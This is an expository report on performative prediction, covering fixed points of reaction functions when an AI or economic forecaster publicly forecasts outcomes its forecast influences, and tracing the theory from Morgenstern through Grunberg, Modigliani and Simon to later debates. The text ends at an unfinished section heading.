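# Fixed points when an AI forecasts preferences it also influences

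## What it means for a forecast to change what it forecasts

A forecast about people can reach them and change how they behave or what they want. Economists call such a forecast a public prediction, as opposed to a private prediction, which stays with the forecaster and so changes nothing. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the machine-learning research, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the worry about this effect to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy it described and so become inaccurate. In 1954, other economists replied by looking for a forecast that already allows for its own effect. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, because it is still correct after people hear it and react.

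Suppose Ana lives in a city and asks an AI system how likely she is to prefer country life to city life in five years. She takes the answer seriously. If the probability is high, she starts spending weekends in villages and lets a few city friendships lapse. If it is low, she joins a local choir and stops looking at cottages. Either way, the forecast is one cause of what she wants five years later.

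The reaction function, written g, gives for each announced forecast p the probability g(p) that then comes about. Ana's is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.2)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.8).

This formula is an invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. If a thousand people in Ana's position all heard a forecast of 0.7, about 715 of them would prefer the country five years later, since g(0.7) = 0.715. Even a forecast of 0 or 1 doesn't make her preference certain, since g(0) = 0.12 and g(1) = 0.88.

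The example also needs a baseline, which is the chance that Ana ends up preferring the country if nobody announces a forecast. For Ana it is 0.4. The formula can't supply this number because it only covers cases where a forecast p is announced. Compared with saying nothing, an AI doubles the chance by announcing 0.8 and halves it by announcing 0.2. These numbers make Ana very suggestible, and real people may be much less so.

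The fixed points are the forecasts with g(p) = p. Setting the formula equal to p and cancelling the p on each side leaves 1.5(p − 0.2)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.8) = 0, whose only solutions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Ana's question therefore has three correct answers, and her baseline of 0.4 is not one of them. If the AI correctly works out that she has a 40% chance of preferring the country when left alone, and tells her so, the chance becomes 38.8%.

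### Stable and unstable fixed points

If announcing 0.4 leads to 0.388, an obvious remedy is for the AI to announce 0.388 instead, work out what that leads to, and repeat until the forecast stops changing. Here is what happens when it starts from 0.4 and from 0.6, on either side of 0.5.

| Rounds of re-forecasting | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.612 |
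| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.361 | 0.639 |
| 10 | 0.258 | 0.742 |
| 20 | 0.204 | 0.796 |

Both sequences start only 0.1 from the fixed point at 0.5, but they move away from it. One settles at 0.2 and the other at 0.8.

The slope of g explains this. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining gap by roughly the slope there. At 0.2 and 0.8 the slope is 0.73, so each round removes about a quarter of the gap. Small disturbances die out, which makes these fixed points stable. At 0.5 the slope is 1.135, so the gap grows by about 13.5% a round, and a forecast of 0.51 leads to 0.5113. This fixed point is unstable. In general, a fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is below −1 or above 1. The set of starting forecasts that lead to a fixed point is its basin. The unstable point is the boundary between two basins, since every forecast that starts below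 0.5 ends at 0.2 and every forecast that starts above it ends at 0.8.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) uses an example with the same structure. A founder asks an AI oracle (a system that only answers questions) how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. The reaction function, also made up, has fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with slopes of about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79. The baseline of 0.4 is below the unstable fixed point at 0.8, so someone who starts from the baseline and keeps re-asking ends up at 0.1 and never learns that a forecast of 0.9 would have been just as accurate.

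Instability is a problem for repeated forecasting but hardly matters for a single announcement. If Ana asks once and the AI announces 0.49 when it was aiming for 0.5, the result is 0.4887, a difference too small to notice. Every forecast between 0.2 and 0.8 misses by less than 0.016. A statistician would need several thousand people in Ana's position to tell an announced 0.4 from the resulting 0.388 with any confidence. The forecaster therefore has more freedom than just the three exact fixed points, because a whole range of forecasts on Ana's curve would be accurate enough.

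Having several fixed points also requires strong influence. Between any two of them, g must rise by as much as p does, so its average slope there is 1. If raising the announcement always moved Ana by less than the increase itself, there would be at most one fixed point, and so no choice between fixed points. Ana's formula assumes that forecasts can move preferences this strongly, but whether real forecasts ever do is an empirical question.

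The rounds in the table are best read as calculations the AI makes before Ana hears anything. If she heard twenty forecasts in a row, she might react to the last one differently than if she had heard it first. The standard machine-learning framework, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it, avoids this problem by assuming that the same model always produces the same response, however often someone deploys it.

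### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it is correct because the forecaster announced it. For example, news that a product is running short acts as a forecast of empty shelves, and the shelves empty because shoppers respond by stocking up. Dolan (2026), in *News about shortages only triggers stockpiling when shoppers start searching online*, reports on a five-year study of supermarket checkout data in which shoppers stockpiled when media coverage coincided with a lot of online searching, but not in response to coverage alone. If people ignore a forecast, the outcome is the same whatever the forecast says, so the reaction function is flat.

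A self-defeating forecast would have been correct if kept private, but publishing it makes it false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a route will be clear, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up. To use invented numbers, suppose the route would have a 5-minute delay with no published forecast, and a published delay of d minutes produces an actual delay of 30 − d. Publishing "5 minutes" then attracts enough drivers to cause a 25-minute delay, while publishing "25 minutes" deters enough of them to bring the delay back to 5. Publishing "15 minutes" produces a 15-minute delay, so that forecast is correct. Even many self-defeating forecasts therefore do not show that no correct public forecast exists.

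Both labels depend on the baseline. Ana's 0.8 is self-fulfilling because she would have been at 0.4 without the forecast. If she would have reached 0.8 anyway, the same forecast would have been accurate but not self-fulfilling. Neither label implies that the outcome is good or bad. A forecast of failure that discourages a founder until her company fails is self-fulfilling, even if everyone wishes the company had survived.

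### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

Ana's question is about a preference, which is easy to confuse with a belief or a behaviour. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's own ranking of one thing above another. A belief is about how things are, such as that village buses stop at six, and behaviour is what a person does, such as moving house. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that choices come from preferences, beliefs and constraints together, so the same preferences lead to different choices when beliefs differ. Ana might come to love the country but stay in town for her job, or move to a village for the rent and miss the city every evening. A forecaster who checks where Ana lives in five years' time is therefore testing a forecast of her behaviour, not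 her preference.

The line between belief and preference is harder to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists changes in beliefs, in values and in tastes as separate sources of preference change. Suppose a forecast of 0.8 leads Ana to conclude that people like her tend to thrive in villages. Her ranking of country over city may then change even though she still cares just as much about quiet and having friends nearby. Alternatively, the forecast might lead her to care more about quiet than she used to. Both are preference changes, since she now wants something she did not want before, but the first would probably reverse if she learned that the belief was false. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state" that covers anything affecting how a person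 evaluates events. This is convenient for the paper's mathematics, but it blurs the difference between informing Ana and altering what she cares about, which matters a great deal in judging whether the influence was legitimate.

Forecasts of all three can change what they forecast, by different routes. A forecast of what people will believe is itself evidence. If a respected pollster announces that most people will soon expect house prices to fall, everyone who hears it has a new reason to expect the same. A forecast can also change a person's behaviour even if they never see it. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

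A forecast can change a preference partly because the person may not have a settled preference yet. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of psychology and economics research on this point in *Constructive Alignment*. People often form a preference only when asked about it, and the wording of the question affects the result. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Acting on a preference can also strengthen it. After choosing, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Someone who asks an AI what she will want in five years presumably has a weak or uncertain preference. If a forecast of 0.8 leads Ana to spend a few weekends in the country, those weekends may strengthen her preference for it.

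Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the nearest thing to an experiment on Ana in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each of whom was weighing two options in a real decision (for about one in six, whether to move somewhere else). Some of them then talked with AI-generated versions of themselves, thirty years older, who had "lived" one option or the other. Of the 38 people who met a future self for each option, 34.2% switched their choice, compared with 10.8% of the 37 who simply thought it over. Those who met only one future self also tended to move towards its option, but those differences were only marginally significant. The future selves described each option as having turned out well and gave no probabilities, so they were not forecasts. The researchers also asked people what they would choose straight afterwards, and did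 not measure what they wanted years later. The result makes this kind of influence plausible but doesn't show the shape of anyone's g.

Language models can already predict individual people's survey answers, up to a point. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave models the earlier answers of 500 members of a long-running German panel and had them answer 183 further questions as each person would. The best result was 78.8% accuracy, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. For example, a prediction of 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because in an earlier study they cite, which used different data, a model given no information about the person scored about 73% on this kind of measure, and random answers scored about 63%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns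 that a model can achieve a low average error on personality questionnaires just by staying close to the population average. The German predictions were also private and concerned answers people had already given, whereas Ana wants a public prediction about a preference she does not have yet.

### Existence, search and choice

We can read Ana's fixed points off the formula, but a forecaster facing a real person has no formula and has to ask whether a fixed point exists at all. The 1954 result is that one exists whenever the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

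Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast exists but left open how to find it. The paper shows that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that stay correct by learning from many observed outcomes. In Ana's case, the AI has less to learn from, because it sees only a single yes or no after five years and never sees what would have followed from a different forecast.

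When there are several fixed points, the forecaster has to choose which one to announce. Heitzig considers this a bigger problem than the influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to let its answer influence them. Accuracy doesn't settle the choice for Ana, because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally correct and, being equally far from one half, equally confident. The choice may depend on the method used to find a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that for some kinds of forecaster it depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds, just as re-forecasting from Ana's baseline leads to 0.2. The choice may also follow a pattern that nobody asked for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a hypothetical model whose users trade on its stock forecasts; it predicts a decline, they sell, and the price falls. Even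 a correct forecast isn't necessarily a good one to announce. Perdomo constructs a case in which the forecasts match the outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation between them.

Ana's case adds a difficulty that stock prices don't have. The AI's announcement helps determine whether she comes to love the country or stays attached to the city, and those two versions of her may well disagree about which number the AI should have announced.

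## 1928 to 1954: the proof that a correct public prediction can exist

The argument over whether a public prediction can be correct began with business forecasting. In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service issued forecasts based on a set of charts called the ABC curves. During a stay at Harvard, Oskar Morgenstern wrote a critique of the whole practice, *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") (Morgenstern, 1928). He gave several reasons why such forecasts could not work, and only one of them depends on people hearing the forecast.

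The others are about how hard an economy is to predict, even if the forecast is never published. Morgenstern thought economies were too complex to show the regular patterns the Harvard forecasters were looking for. According to *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), he also considered economic data unfit for statistical inference, because the samples were small and their members too different from one another.

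Publishing a forecast creates another problem. Morgenstern wrote that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's 2014 history, *Fortune Tellers*). He illustrated this with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes, who is on a train to Dover. If Moriarty expects to find him in Dover, Holmes should get off at a station on the way. But if Moriarty works that out, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in real economies, where many people are guessing about one another at once. He kept working on the puzzle for years, and it reappears in the book on game theory that he published with the mathematician John von Neumann in 1944.

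According to this argument, forecasts work the same way. If a forecaster corrects a number to allow for people's reaction, people will react to the corrected number too.

Morgenstern's argument has a gap. He described a chain of corrections that never ends, but to prove that correct public forecasts are impossible, he needed to show that every number the forecaster could publish would cause a reaction that makes it wrong. Repeated correction from Ana's baseline never quite finishes either, yet she has three correct forecasts. To refute Morgenstern, a critic therefore had to find only one number that would still be correct after it was published.

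### Merton's bank and Popper's Oedipus effect

Before anyone did that, the American sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to forecasts that come true because they are published. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank, the Last National, which is in good health one Wednesday morning in 1932. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and enough depositors believe it to form long queues at the counters. A bank lends out much of the money people deposit, so even a sound one can't pay everybody at once, and by the end of Thursday the Last National is insolvent.

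Merton saw this as peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. His definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a little narrower than the one in this report, because the prophecy has to begin as a false belief about the situation, which then leads people to do things that make it true. He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

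Merton worried most that a self-fulfilling prophecy looks like a correct one afterwards. Whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right. His main subject was racial prejudice, where he thought people made this mistake constantly. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, unemployed after the First World War and barred from unionised jobs, then took jobs opened up by strikes, and the unionists counted this as evidence for their view. To show that exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers.

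That comparison is weaker than an experiment, because the industries that changed their rules may have differed in other ways too. But it is the right kind of evidence, because a record of accurate forecasts doesn't show whether the forecaster had insight or influence. Distinguishing the two requires finding out what happens when the forecast is different or absent, which means learning the baseline or some other part of g.

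In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, whether it helps to cause the event or to prevent it. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent this, so he grows up without knowing who his father is, and later kills him in a fight, thinking he is a stranger. Like Merton, Popper at first thought the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he later decided that expectations play a similar part in biology.

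Everyone in the myth is trying to make the prophecy false, whereas Merton's depositors were each trying to save their own money, not to ruin the bank. Whether a forecast comes true therefore depends on the combined outcome of people's separate efforts, which the reaction function describes, and knowing whether they welcome the forecast or fight it is not enough to determine that outcome.

### Grunberg and Modigliani's proof

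In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked under what conditions a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true. They modeled the market for an ordinary commodity. Palacio-Vera (2023) gives the fullest recent account of their model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

They first set aside Morgenstern's worries about data and complexity by assuming that a correct private prediction is possible. A forecaster who knows the market's equations can then solve them for the price. One of those equations gives the price that suppliers expect, because suppliers decide how much to produce before they know what it will sell for.

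Now the forecaster announces a price P. Suppliers take it into account and produce more or less than they otherwise would, and the market arrives at some price p. The forecaster can calculate p for any P by solving the equations again with P included in what suppliers expect. Grunberg and Modigliani write this relationship as p = R(P), where R is the reaction function g. A correct public prediction is a fixed point of R, a price P* for which R(P*) = P*.

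Under this assumption, the forecaster can privately predict what would happen after each possible announcement, then look for an announcement that matches its own predicted result. Predicting publicly requires this extra search, but no new kind of knowledge about the market.

Two conditions guarantee a match. The first is boundedness, which means the outcome always stays between two fixed limits. For example, a price can't fall below zero, and some price M is too high for the market ever to reach. The second is continuity, which means the outcome doesn't jump.

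For a single price, the proof needs only a theorem from a first calculus course. Let h(P) = g(P) − P, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.

- At P = 0, h(0) = g(0), which is zero or more, because prices are never negative.
- At P = M, h(M) = g(M) − M, which is zero or less, because the price never exceeds M.

If h is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point and the proof is finished. Otherwise h is positive at 0 and negative at M. Since g is continuous, so is h, and by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. So there is a P* between 0 and M where h(P*) = 0, which means g(P*) = P*.

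The lowest possible forecast can't be too high, and the highest can't be too low. If the error changes gradually as the forecast moves from one to the other, some forecast must have zero error.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version of this as a drawing exercise, which they credit to Herbert Simon, the third person to publish on the question in 1954. The exercise uses a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. It is impossible to draw a line from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square, lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal. They call this result the GMS theorem, after Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon.

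The proof requires the reaction function to be both bounded and continuous. Suppose that every announced price led traders to bid one dollar more, so that g(P) = P + 1. This function is continuous, but no forecast is correct. Boundedness rules it out, since traders eventually run out of money. Continuity rules out a function that jumps over the diagonal, where g(P) = P. Later criticism, including *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), disputed whether real reactions are continuous.

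The proof isn't specific to prices. For Ana, a forecast of 0 is too low and a forecast of 1 is too high, so some forecast in between must be correct.

### Several prices at once

A forecaster who announces several numbers together needs a stronger theorem, because each announcement can affect all the outcomes. Take wheat and barley, with invented numbers again. If the forecaster announces W for wheat and B for barley, the prices that result are

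wheat: 60 − 0.5W + 0.25B

barley: 25 − 0.5B + 0.25W.

A higher forecast of the wheat price leads farmers to plant more wheat and less barley, which lowers the price of wheat and raises the price of barley. The announced price can be anything from 0 to 100 for wheat and from 0 to 50 for barley, and the formulas always give prices within those ranges.

The intermediate value theorem can handle only one price at a time. With two prices, correcting one forecast can make the other wrong. If barley is announced at 0, the correct forecast for wheat is 40, but barley then sells for 35. With the wheat forecast still at 40, changing the barley forecast to 23.3 makes it correct, but wheat then sells for 45.8. Both forecasts are correct only when wheat is announced at 44 and barley at 24.

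With straight-line formulas like these, anyone can find the pair by solving two equations. The reactions of a real market may follow any sort of curve, so Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. It applies to any closed, bounded set of possible announcements that is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every continuous function from such a set into itself has at least one fixed point. The box of possible wheat and barley prices qualifies, and so does a box with a thousand prices in it. If the set isn't convex, there may be no fixed point. A flat ring, for example, isn't convex because it has a hole, and turning it by a quarter of a circle moves every point.

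### A market where trial and error fails

The proof guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster also has to find it. Suppose that farmers believe whatever price the forecaster announces for next season, and plant accordingly. A high forecast leads to a large harvest and a low price. The price that results from announcing P, in dollars a sack, is

g(P) = max(0, 100 − 1.5P).

The maximum only keeps the price from going negative. Announcing 50 yields a price of 25, so that forecast is badly wrong. The fixed point is 40, since announcing it yields a price of 40. It is the only one because the price falls as the forecast rises, so the two can be equal only once.

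A forecaster who doesn't know the formula might announce 50 the first year, see a price of 25, and announce 25 the next year. The table shows what happens when the forecaster always announces the previous year's price.

| Season | Announced price | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 90.63 |
| 5 | 90.63 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 |

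From then on the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 forever. The slope of g at 40 is −1.5, so each correction lands on the other side of 40 and 1.5 times as far away. The fixed point is unstable, and starting close to it only delays the alternation. This is the endless chain of reactions Morgenstern described, even though a forecast of 40 would have been correct.

The failure comes from this method of correcting. A forecaster who moves only halfway towards the last result each time announces 50, then 37.5, then 40.6, then 39.8, and closes in on 40. Palacio-Vera finds a similar pattern in a model where the public does the correcting. In one version, everybody does the opposite of what they expect others to do. The swings continue forever at the same size if people fully correct their expectations after each mistake, but die away if they correct only in part.

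Another method is to halve the range of possible answers each season. If the price comes in below the forecast, the forecast was too high, and if it comes in above, the forecast was too low. But every trial takes a harvest, and the method assumes that farmers respond to the tenth forecast exactly as they would have to the first, even after nine wrong ones. It also has no simple counterpart when the forecaster has to get many prices right together.

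Farmers who had seen those nine mistakes would probably stop believing the forecasts, which would also change the correct public prediction. Suppose that without a forecast they would expect a price of 50 and plant for that. The price would then be 25, and a forecaster who kept quiet could predict this baseline correctly. If farmers give the announcement and their own guess of 50 equal weight, the correct public prediction is about 35.7. A forecaster who wrongly assumes full belief and announces 40 will see a price of 32.5.

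So the market has a different fixed point for each degree of trust, and the forecaster has to know how much trust there is. Palacio-Vera considers this a severe demand and says forecasters may never discover the correct public prediction even if one exists. He also cites 1964 work by the economist K. W. Rothschild, who added public forecasts to a standard model of farm prices. In that model, the price reached its equilibrium, through smaller and smaller swings, only if the forecasts were perfect.

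In the example, the forecaster can more easily learn to predict correctly when farmers only partly believe the announcement. If they give it half the weight, the slope of the reaction function becomes −0.75, and the naive method of announcing last season's price now works.

### Simon's elections

Simon asked the same question about elections. According to Perdomo, Simon said he had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek. His paper treats a candidate's share of the vote as a function of the share that a published poll predicts. Voters may respond to a poll by moving to the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (an underdog effect). A share of the vote is always bounded, since it lies between 0 and 100%. If the response is also continuous, some published forecast will match the result.

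An election forecast can also be right in a looser sense, by naming the winner. In a two-candidate race, this means the forecast and the result are on the same side of 50%. A forecast that matches the result always names the winner, unless the race is tied. If a pollster instead publishes what voters intended before they saw the poll, the forecast may name the wrong candidate.

Suppose a candidate called Baker would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll. In the table, voters respond to each percentage point by which Baker's published share is above or below 50%. Their response can move at most 8% of the vote. These numbers are made up, and some effects are deliberately large.

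| Effect of each published point above 50% | Baker's result if the poll says 52% | Forecasts that match the result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker loses 0.5 points (weak underdog) | 51% | 51.3% |
| Baker loses 1.5 points (strong underdog) | 49% | 50.8% |
| Baker gains 0.5 points (weak bandwagon) | 53% | 54% |
| Baker gains 1.5 points (strong bandwagon) | 55% | 44%, 46% and 60% |

With a bandwagon effect, the published 52% is always right about the winner but wrong about the margin, because the response adds to Baker's lead. With an underdog effect, the poll is right about the winner as long as the response takes away less than the two points Baker has above 50%. In the second row it takes away three, so she loses despite the forecast.

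The pollster in that row could have published 50.8% instead. The underdog effect would then have taken 1.2 points from Baker and left her with exactly 50.8%. When the only reaction is an underdog effect, a forecast that matches the result always has the same winner as an election without a poll. A forecast that Baker would lose would have helped her, and since she was already ahead, she would have won.

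Bandwagon effects offer no such protection. In the last row, a pollster will be exactly right by publishing either 44%, in which case Baker loses, or 60%, in which case she wins. The pollster could publish either figure without lying about the result, and could defend it afterwards by pointing to the count. A theorem that correct forecasts exist doesn't help the pollster choose between them. Whether voters ever follow polls this strongly has to be measured.

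*Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) gives one explanation of why sensible people would follow a poll. In the model, voters care about a candidate's positions and ability to govern, but only some voters know how able the candidates are. For the rest, a good poll is a sign that informed voters think well of a candidate, so it makes sense for some of them to switch.

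A poll lead is an imperfect sign of ability, because a candidate can also lead when the public has moved towards that candidate's politics. Uninformed voters can't separate the two causes, so they credit part of any such move to ability. After a swing to the right, the right-wing candidate wins by more than if there had been no polls or if everyone had known the candidates' abilities. Voters in the model change their ranking of the candidates because the poll has changed their beliefs about ability, while their own political positions stay the same. This is the first of the two routes by which a forecast might change Ana's preference.

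### What the proofs settled

The 1954 papers answered Morgenstern's argument from publication. If people's reactions are continuous and the outcome is bounded, at least one public forecast will come true, however strongly people react to it. The papers did not answer his objections about data and complexity, and Grunberg and Modigliani did not claim otherwise. They concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is private prediction, which they had assumed at the start to be possible.

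That conclusion depends on how people react to the forecast. Palacio-Vera describes groups in which everyone does what they expect the others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Without an announcement, the outcome depends on expectations that can shift suddenly, so even an excellent forecaster may be unable to predict it privately. But if everyone fully believes a public forecast, they expect each other to act as it predicts, and so they do. A correct public prediction is therefore possible even when a correct private one isn't, and it depends mainly on the forecaster's credibility.

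Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct public prediction is possible in principle. They did not prove that there is only one correct forecast, and the strong bandwagon has three. They also did not give a method for finding one, a problem the forecaster in the grain market would face. A correct forecast may also be harmful to announce, as was the public prediction that the Last National would fail.

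Their standard of correctness was also modest, because it concerned a single total, such as a market price or a share of the vote. Perdomo points out that for a forecaster who makes separate predictions about many people, the equivalent requirement is only that the average forecast equals the average outcome. An AI could meet this standard by telling two thousand people that each has a 60% chance of coming to prefer the country, even if 90% of one half and 30% of the other half came to prefer it.

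## 1954 to 2006: when the proof fails, and when there are several correct predictions

Suppose Ana is contrary, so any forecast of her preference pushes her the other way. If the AI announces less than 0.5, the chance that she comes to prefer the country is 0.9. If it announces 0.5 or more, the chance is 0.1. No forecast is correct, because only 0.1 and 0.9 could be, and announcing either one produces the other. The best the AI can do is announce 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4.

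The 1954 theorems don't cover this Ana, because her reaction jumps at 0.5. Suppose it fell in a straight line instead, from 0.9 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.51. Then 0.5 would be correct, but the AI would have to hit it almost exactly, since announcing 0.505 would lead to 0.3. So even when continuity guarantees a correct forecast, a forecaster who makes ordinary small errors can miss it badly. (Choosing the announcement at random is another way round a jump, as Perdomo proves.)

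The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome must equal it at some point unless the outcome jumps down past it. If people always move in the same direction when the forecast changes, at least one correct forecast exists, however abruptly they move, and there may be several. If they always move in the opposite direction, there is at most one, and there may be none.

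### Whole votes and round numbers

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was wrong to treat a share of the vote as continuous, because votes come in whole numbers. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives the example of a town of ten voters, where a candidate can get 40% or 50% but not 42%, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply.

Simon published a reply to his critics the same year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The natural defence of his proof is that a continuous curve is a good approximation when there are many voters. To see how good, suppose that in the town of ten, a candidate gets 6 votes if the forecast is 5 or fewer, and 5 votes if the forecast is 6 or more. No forecast is exactly right, but forecasts of 5 and 6 are each wrong by only one vote.

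The same holds for any number of voters, as long as raising the forecast by one vote never lowers the candidate's result by more than one vote. The result minus the forecast is zero or more when the forecast is no votes, and zero or less when the forecast is every vote. Each one-vote increase in the forecast lowers this difference by at most two, so it must equal 1, 0 or −1 for some forecast. In a city of a million voters, an error of one vote is 0.0001 percentage points. Aubert was right that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the whole-number problem makes almost no difference to an election forecast.

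Harel also describes an objection from *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* that polls reach voters as round numbers. A voter who hears 42.9% reacts as if it were 43%. This too usually makes little difference. In the strong underdog example, the exact forecast for Baker was 50.8%. If a newspaper rounded it to 51%, Baker would get 50.5%, so the published forecast would be off by half a point but still right about the winner.

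A more serious objection in the same paper is that Simon's proof depends mainly on a claim about society, not on mathematics. The theorem assumes that voters have a reaction function, meaning that they respond to a given poll in a settled way, and no theorem can establish that they do. The argument over whole numbers continued anyway. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow insisted that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete choices, after the economist Steven Durlauf had written in a review that this objection missed the point.

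Prices may have larger jumps. Harel cites the sociologist Richard Henshel, who took the habit of pricing goods at $39.99 as evidence that many shoppers refuse to pay $40, so demand drops suddenly there. But a jump at $40 rules out a correct forecast only if the outcome is above the forecast for forecasts just under $40, below it for forecasts just over $40, and never equal to it anywhere else. Harel accepts that without continuity, whether a correct forecast exists depends on the particular case.

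### People who want the forecast to fail

Contrary Ana reacts against forecasts by temperament, but some people have a reason to prove a forecaster wrong. Harel models this as a game in which the forecaster announces a number and a person who controls the outcome then picks a different one, so the forecaster always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani noticed this case in 1954 and compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player must show their coin first. They thought it had little practical importance.

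Harel disagrees, and imagines wheat growers who sell at a price fixed by the government. An official forecasts how much they will produce at that price. The growers deliberately produce less than forecast, at some cost to themselves, so that the shortage discredits the official and the minister raises the price. Shortages often follow price controls, but they have other explanations, and firms that planned a shortage would hide it. The growers would also have to act together, because no single grower controls the national harvest.

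Ana has more control over her own behaviour than a grower has over the harvest. She could stay in the city purely to spite the AI. She would find it harder to falsify a forecast of her preferences, because people can't usually decide to stop wanting something.

Harel also claims that creative reactions always make a correct public prediction impossible. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody can stop it, and the news prompts an engineer to invent a way of stopping it that nobody could have predicted. As Harel acknowledges, though, people also invent things when nobody has forecast anything, so creativity is partly an obstacle to private prediction. His claim also seems too strong, because a forecaster could announce a probability that leaves room for an invention, although choosing the right probability would be very hard.

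### Whether a forecaster can catch up

Philosophers took up the 1954 result under the name "reflexive prediction". In a 1963 paper with that title, Roger Buck called a prediction reflexive if making it public changed whether it came true, because people believed it and acted on it. He also required that something about this process be abnormal or unexpected. In his example, a forecast of low wheat prices leads farmers to plant something else, so prices stay up.

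Buck thought a correct public prediction was possible, and explained it with the chain of corrections that had worried Morgenstern. Buck argued that if the corrected forecasts converge, the forecaster eventually reaches one that matches how people behave after hearing it.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake about their theorem. A forecaster who knows the reaction function can solve for the fixed point and announce it the first time, without a run of failures. A correct forecast can also exist even if the corrections never converge, as in the grain market.

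Buck's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the reaction function is continuous and stays the same, and the corrected forecasts converge, their limit is a fixed point. But when there are several fixed points, as with Ana, the initial forecast determines which one they reach.

Buck's definition depends on whether announcing a prediction changes it from true to false, which fits badly with forecasts of probabilities. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gives an example in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each decide by tossing a coin. Jones wins only if all ten vote for him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If an analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him, and Smith now has the 1 in 1,024 chance. The broadcast swaps the candidates' chances without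 making either result certain. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if announcing it changes the probability of the event. Forecasts of Ana's preference are weakly reflexive.

Kopec also shows that announcing a prediction can change how strongly its success supports the theory behind it. Three people are choosing between candidates X and Y by tossing coins, and an analyst's theory is that the first of them will vote for X. If the theory is true, X has a 3/4 chance of winning, and if it is false, 1/4, so a win for X is three times as likely under the theory. Now suppose the analyst announces that X will win, and this persuades the second voter to back X. X's chance of winning becomes 1 if the theory is true and 1/2 if it is false, so a win is only twice as likely under the theory and is weaker evidence for it. If the announcement made X certain to win whether or not the theory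 was true, the win would be no evidence for the theory.

### A forecast that uses the prices it moves

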